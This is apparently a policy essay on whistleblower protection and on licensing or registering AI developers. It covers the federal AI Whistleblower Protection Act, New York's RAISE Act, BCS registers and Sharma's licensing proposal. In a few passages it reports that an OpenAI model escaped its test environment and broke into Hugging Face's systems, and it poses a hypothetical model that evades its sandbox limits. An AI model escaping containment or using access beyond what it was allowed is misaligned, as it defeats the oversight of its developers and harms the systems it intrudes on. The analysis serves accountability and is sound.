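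The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in the U.S. Senate in May 2025, would protect current and former employees and independent contractors anywhere in the AI industry. They could report security lapses that might let someone steal advanced AI, violations of federal law, and any failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The bill doesn't require that the danger threaten a minimum number of casualties. Workers could report to regulators, law enforcement, the attorney general, members of Congress or someone with authority inside the company. A worker who suffered retaliation could get reinstatement and double back pay, and no contract could waive these rights.

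The words "failure to appropriately respond" could weaken the bill considerably. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, argue that a worker would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company had handled it badly. An employer could point to any response, however superficial, and say that the law did not protect the report. Gitau and colleagues also note that the bill leaves out researchers at independent organisations who test a company's models but are not its employees or contractors.

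Congress had not passed the bill by September 2026. Smulison's *The Future of AI Regulation* describes both the Senate version and its House companion as pending. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. A broader draft called the Great American AI Act contained its own protections.

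New York already had a stronger general whistleblower law than California. It covers contractors and protects people who report a danger of significant harm to even one person. The state has since added rules for AI companies. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026) describes an alert in which the state's attorney general asked AI workers to report such practices through a confidential online portal, where they can remain anonymous.

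### A right to report and a duty to report

None of these laws requires individual AI developers to report anything, and companies often have no duty either. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) found no broad American requirement to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. SB 53's incident reports are an exception, but that duty falls on the company. A developer who notices a danger and says nothing has usually broken no law. The developer's legal position is close to that of the defence engineer in Case 82-5, who was free to decide by his own conscience whether to speak out, except that the developer may have some protection against dismissal.

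In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Suppose an employee had foreseen this and warned managers, who dismissed the warning. Under rule II.1.a, an engineer who judged that property was in danger would have had to tell an outside authority, and the company could have fired the engineer for it. Under the federal bill, the employee could have told a regulator with some protection, but would not have had to tell anyone. Sayidali and colleagues consider it unclear whether current law would have protected the employee at all. SB 53 would have helped if the employee was "covered" and had reason to expect catastrophic harm, or if the company had broken the law.

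A duty to report overruled safety objections changes a manager's incentives before anyone reports, because replacing an engineer who complains achieves little if the replacement must report too. But a duty without protection leaves engineers to bear the consequences of reporting, as BART's engineers did, and many people will not report on those terms. A duty could also produce too many reports, because people who face punishment for silence have a reason to pass on weak suspicions. That risk is greater in AI than in structural engineering, since a developer often cannot calculate how likely a model is to cause harm. The IEEE's implied term would have combined this duty with protection by barring employers from dismissing engineers for carrying it out.

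NSPE's code requires engineers to withdraw from a project if the client insists on plans that do not meet engineering standards. The federal bill protects people who report or who assist an investigation, but not people who refuse an order. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to also protect workers who refuse orders they reasonably believe would break federal law or a state AI law. Even then, a developer could report that a model is dangerous but still be fired for refusing to help release it, if the release is legal. This is one reason the law professor Chinmayi Sharma argues that AI engineers need a licence.

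## Proposals to bind AI developers by the same duty

Proposals to bind AI developers to this duty differ mainly in what happens to someone who ignores it. A code alone need not carry any penalty. With a professional register, the developer could lose a title, and with a licence, they could also lose the right to do the work.

### A code alone

AI developers already have many codes of ethics. Mittelstadt (2019) reported in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* that at least 84 public and private initiatives had published ethical principles for AI. ACM, the computing society that opposed licensing software engineers in 1999, has a broader code for everyone who works in computing. It revised the code in 2018, for the first time since 1992, and expects computing professionals to consistently support the public good.

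McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether the code affects what developers say they would do. They gave 11 short dilemmas, most drawn from questions programmers had posted online, to 63 software engineering students and 105 American professionals with at least five years' experience. Participants imagined they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half read that the company's culture rested on the ACM code, and saw a short version with a link to the full text. The others read only that the company had strong ethical standards. For each dilemma, participants chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

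Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference to responses on any of the 11 dilemmas, for students or professionals. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in diesel cars detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during those tests. Of the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code said they would write the test-evading software, as did 21 of the 56 who had not.

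This is some evidence against relying on a code, but the study was small enough to miss a moderate effect. On a dilemma about the responsibility to report, 71 per cent of the professionals who had seen the code chose the more popular answer, compared with 59 per cent of those who had not. With about 50 people in each group, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. All the participants had also read that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment measured what the code adds to a general appeal. McNamara and colleagues cite six earlier experiments in other fields that found fewer unethical decisions when people had a code, and two that found no significant effect.

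Knowing about a real case may influence students more. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal said they would write the software, compared with 12 of the other 44. But the researchers did not assign students to hear about the scandal, and those who remembered it may have been more careful to begin with.

Gogoll, Zuber and colleagues (2020) argue in *Ethics in the Software Development Process* that codes of ethics for software developers might fail because most of them list values, such as privacy and transparency, that are too abstract to determine what a developer should do. Developers can then pick the value that suits them or follow their gut. The paramountcy clause is somewhat better, because it at least ranks public safety above an engineer's other duties.

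### A professional register

BCS, the UK's chartered institute for IT, wants to combine a code of conduct with a public register. Its *Trustworthy Technology* (2025) recommends making registration a condition of all public-sector technology jobs, including those at contractors. Registered people would have to meet independent standards of competence, keep their skills up to date and follow the code. Another BCS paper, *Advancing standards, skills and careers across the AI community*, extends the aim to every high-stakes technology role, including those in private companies that run critical infrastructure.

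Registration would remain voluntary for developers who do no public work. BCS relies mainly on the government's power as an employer and customer. That could work well for a firm that builds a benefits system under contract, but it would have less effect on a company that trains a general-purpose model and sells access to everyone. BCS would apply the rule first to the senior people delivering a public contract, who may have had no part in training the model.

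In a survey of 2,202 UK adults that BCS commissioned from YouGov in August 2025, 85 per cent agreed that IT professionals whose systems affect the public should have to join a register and follow an independent code, and 82 per cent wanted registered or chartered status for high-impact AI roles. The result probably overstates how firmly people hold this view, because the statement about a register, as BCS reports it, compared IT professionals with doctors and lawyers and mentioned no costs. BCS also has an interest in the answer, since it runs the register it recommends.

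BCS can revoke a member's chartered status, a senior professional title. According to UKAuthority's *BCS advocates that unethical tech leaders should be struck off*, BCS promised in 2024 to revoke the status of any member found to have broken its code in the Post Office Horizon affair. Faulty accounting software in that affair led to the wrongful conviction of hundreds of branch managers. Someone who loses the title can still work for any employer that doesn't require it.

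BCS returned to the subject after AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports a speech that September by Emma Logan, the deputy president of BCS. She compared AI with medicine, law and engineering, but the "emerging profession" she described was AI assurance, the work of checking AI systems rather than building them. An outside checker has less to fear from a company's managers than the company's own developers do, though the company can still hire a different checker.

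### A licence

In its position statement, NSPE calls for people who "design, develop, deploy, or oversee" AI systems with a direct impact on public safety to meet the standards of professional engineering licensure. An earlier version did not include people who deploy AI. NSPE also wants other technical staff to meet the same ethical standards, so that the whole team holds public safety paramount.

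NSPE doesn't define what counts as a direct impact on public safety. Software that controls a power grid clearly has one, but a general-purpose model may endanger people only because of what a user does with it. The statement also doesn't mention the industrial exemption. If states licensed AI developers but kept the exemption, most people who build models inside AI companies could keep working without a licence.

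*AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), by Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, proposes a more detailed plan, under which only licensed engineers could build commercial AI products. Their degrees would have to cover safety and ethics, which few AI programmes now require. A federal board that included members of the public would grant the licences. The profession would write detailed practice standards and keep revising them, as psychiatrists do with their diagnostic manual. Colleagues or members of the public could report engineers to a tribunal, which could fine them or suspend or revoke their licences.

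Licensed engineers could also face malpractice suits, including suits by people who had never dealt with their employer. Courts would judge them by "customary care". Under this standard, a jury decides whether the engineer followed practices that a responsible part of the profession accepts, and may not substitute its own idea of what was reasonable. Sharma expects employers to pay for malpractice insurance, which would give them a reason not to demand risky work.

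Her opening example is the rush to build AI tools for COVID-19. One review she cites examined 62 models for diagnosing patients or predicting how they would fare, and found none fit for clinical use. Doctors were already using some tools of this kind on patients. The case for licensing is strong here because developers made basic errors in training and testing that a competent colleague could have recognised, but it is weaker when a model fails in a way that nobody in the field understands.

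Sharma repeated the proposal in October 2026 in *To Ensure AI Safety, a Hippocratic 'Oath' for Developers*, an interview with Gosier (2026). She said a profession would let engineers refuse an order "without having to resign". She also warned that it was "not a quick fix", because professions develop as their members meet, share knowledge and form common norms.

### The physician's duty and the engineer's

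*Setting a Higher Bar* (Sharma, 2023) models its oath on medicine's, but the duty it describes is closer to the engineer's. A physician's first duty is to the patient, who is usually both the client and the person at risk. An engineer's client is often not the person at risk, so engineering codes had to rank the two. Sharma gives the example of a bridge that a city commissions and whose collapse would harm its citizens. The client and the person at risk are often different in AI too, as when a police force buys a facial recognition system and someone it misidentifies goes to jail.

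Mittelstadt argues that AI development has no equivalent of the patient, whose interests come first in medicine. Developers, users and the people affected often want different things, and managers press developers to favour the company. He concludes that principles borrowed from medicine may work less well in AI. His objection applies less to the engineers' paramountcy clause, because it was written for engineers whose clients and employers may want something that endangers others.

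"Do no harm" is also harder to apply to releasing a product than to treating a patient. A surgeon can weigh an operation's harm against its benefit to the same person, who can consent. A model may help millions of users and injure someone who never used it. Taken literally, the oath would prevent almost any release, much as the broadest reading of "the public" would forbid aeroplanes. Sharma treats the oath as an ideal rather than a promise about outcomes. That reading avoids a near-total ban but leaves someone else to decide how much risk is acceptable.

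Most American engineers work under exemptions from licensing. Sharma overlooks these exemptions in writing that "every other form of engineering, from civil to electrical" already uses the licensing system. Medicine is the better model in this respect, because a doctor employed by a hospital still needs a licence.

### Who would sign for a failed safety test

Suppose an AI company is about to release a model. In one safety test, the model sometimes gets around the limits of its test environment, and nobody knows why. Managers tell the developer who ran the tests to approve the release anyway.

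A developer bound only by a code of ethics can refuse on grounds of conscience to approve an unsafe release, but the company can ask someone else. A registered developer who approves the release might lose a title that the company never required. Under a licensing system, the developer's livelihood would depend on whether they approved it, but only if the law covered that developer and gave their approval legal force.

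Sharma proposes using the Hyatt Regency case as a precedent. The American Society of Civil Engineers found that the engineer whose seal approved the final design was responsible for every part of the structure. She suggests that whoever gives final approval to an AI product should likewise answer for all of it, from the choice of training data to red-teaming, in which testers try to make the system misbehave. Someone would then be accountable however many teams the company divided the work among.

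It is less clear that the developer in the example would need a licence. Sharma is sure that training a model counts as AI engineering but would let the licensing board decide whether testing one does. She prefers this to a fixed legal definition because professions change, as medicine did when nurse practitioners took over some of physicians' work. The flexibility is useful, but a company could avoid the requirement by giving final approval to someone just outside the board's definition. A rule that only a licensed person may approve a release would be harder to evade than one based on job descriptions.

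Sharma would also leave out academic researchers and open-source contributors, reasoning that a physician doing laboratory research is not practising medicine. That comparison works for someone who publishes a paper, but it works badly for someone who publishes a capable model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, because anyone can then download and run the model.

Even a licensed signer might not have responsible charge of the work, because AI agents now write most of the code at the leading AI companies. A developer who sets the design, checks the agents' work as it proceeds and can reject it might qualify. One who only reads through the finished program is much like an engineer who stamps a stranger's drawing. Reading all the code would not be enough, because a model's behaviour also depends on its training. Mittelstadt noted in 2019 that often no single person fully understands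 an AI system.

Sharma's rule specifies who would answer for the model, but not whether that person could have known it was safe. This matters less than usual in the example, because the developer knows that the model failed a test and that nobody can explain the failure.

### What standard the signer would have to meet

A common objection to licensing is that AI has no settled standards by which to judge the signer. ACM made the same objection about software. Sharma attributes it to Bryan Choi, a professor of law and computer science, but Choi's *AI Malpractice* (2024) makes a different argument, about how courts should assign liability. He thinks a standard of customary care suits work that relies on judgement rather than exact science, carries a high risk of bad outcomes and provides a service society can't do without. He thinks AI development meets the first two conditions, though it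 meets the first less clearly than ordinary software does, and he doubts that it meets the third.

Under Choi's scheme, scientific uncertainty is therefore a reason to apply a professional standard. If experts came to agree on how to build AI, courts could apply the ordinary standard of reasonable care. Until AI became essential, he favoured strict liability, under which whoever creates the risk pays for the harm even if they were careful. Lawmakers applied strict liability to early air travel. In 2024 Choi doubted whether society depends on AI, but that doubt weakens as more people rely on the technology.

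Sharma answers the objection by arguing that some standards already exist, such as sound statistics and red-teaming, and that licensing would force the field to develop more. Professions begin with crude rules against the worst practices and refine them later. A board could start by forbidding anyone to approve a release while a failed safety test remains unexplained. It could do this without knowing how to make the model safe, but it would have to decide which tests are compulsory, because otherwise a company could drop a test it expected to fail.

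A developer who signs off on a model with unexplained failures could argue that other companies release such models too. This defence might succeed unless the standards for AI developers override customary practice. The engineers in the Hyatt case tried a similar defence and lost because Missouri's statute overrode custom.

Someone would also have to enforce the rules. Sharma concedes that medical boards discipline too few doctors, partly because they lack money and staff. She suggests funding the AI board properly and perhaps giving enforcement to a separate agency such as the Federal Trade Commission. In an interview published by Fordham, she also proposed barring board members from practising while they serve, or reserving half the seats for people from other fields. These measures would reduce members' temptation to protect colleagues. The board would still need experts who could understand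 a failed test, and many of them will have worked for AI companies. By Sharma's figures, more than twice as many AI PhDs went into industry as into universities in 2021.

### Whether a refusal would stop the release

Even if the developer refuses to sign, the release might still go ahead, because companies decide what to sell. Gogoll and colleagues leave the choice of whether to build a product to society and management, and give developers some freedom in how to build it. A developer who suspects that managers have overlooked a serious ethical problem should check whether they have. But in the example, the managers already know about the failed test and want to proceed.

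Sharma answers by comparing AI companies to hospitals. A hospital's board sets the budget, but it cannot order cuts that would force doctors to commit malpractice. A licensed AI engineer could likewise refuse such orders, and a company that insisted on them would expose itself to liability.

The comparison depends on the law requiring a licensed person for the task. A hospital can't replace a surgeon who refuses to operate with an administrator. An AI company could let an executive approve the release unless the law required a licensed engineer's signature, as Massachusetts did for gas plans after the Merrimack Valley explosions. Even then, the company could look for a licensed engineer who judged the risk differently, and customary care allows for such disagreements. Licensing engineers also does not bind an executive who overrules one. Under a BCS proposal reported by FutureScot, chief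 executives and directors who make decisions about AI would share the accountability.

The security expert Bruce Schneier (2024), in *Licensing AI Engineers*, saw the appeal of Sharma's plan but was not sure it was feasible. Sharma expects resistance from an industry with libertarian leanings. She points out that doctors also lobbied against licensing, but changed their minds when patients began suing them in large numbers. She answers the complaint that licences would slow innovation by arguing that research could continue freely and that fewer bad products would reach the market.

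Antitrust law is a more specific obstacle. Licensing boards run by practitioners have a history of limiting entry to keep fees up, a problem that Sharma's proposed limits on board membership partly address. A professional rule against releasing certain models would also restrain competing companies. Sharma imagines the profession forbidding engineers to publish the most capable models as open source, so that Meta could not make its employees do it. If a private society adopted that rule, a company prevented from releasing a model could call it an agreement to suppress competition, and the Supreme Court's 1978 ruling against NSPE would make safety a poor defence.

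In September 2026, the Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had entered an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. A rule that a federal board adopted under an act of Congress would be much safer from antitrust challenges than one that engineers or companies agreed on among themselves, because Congress can make exceptions to its own antitrust laws.
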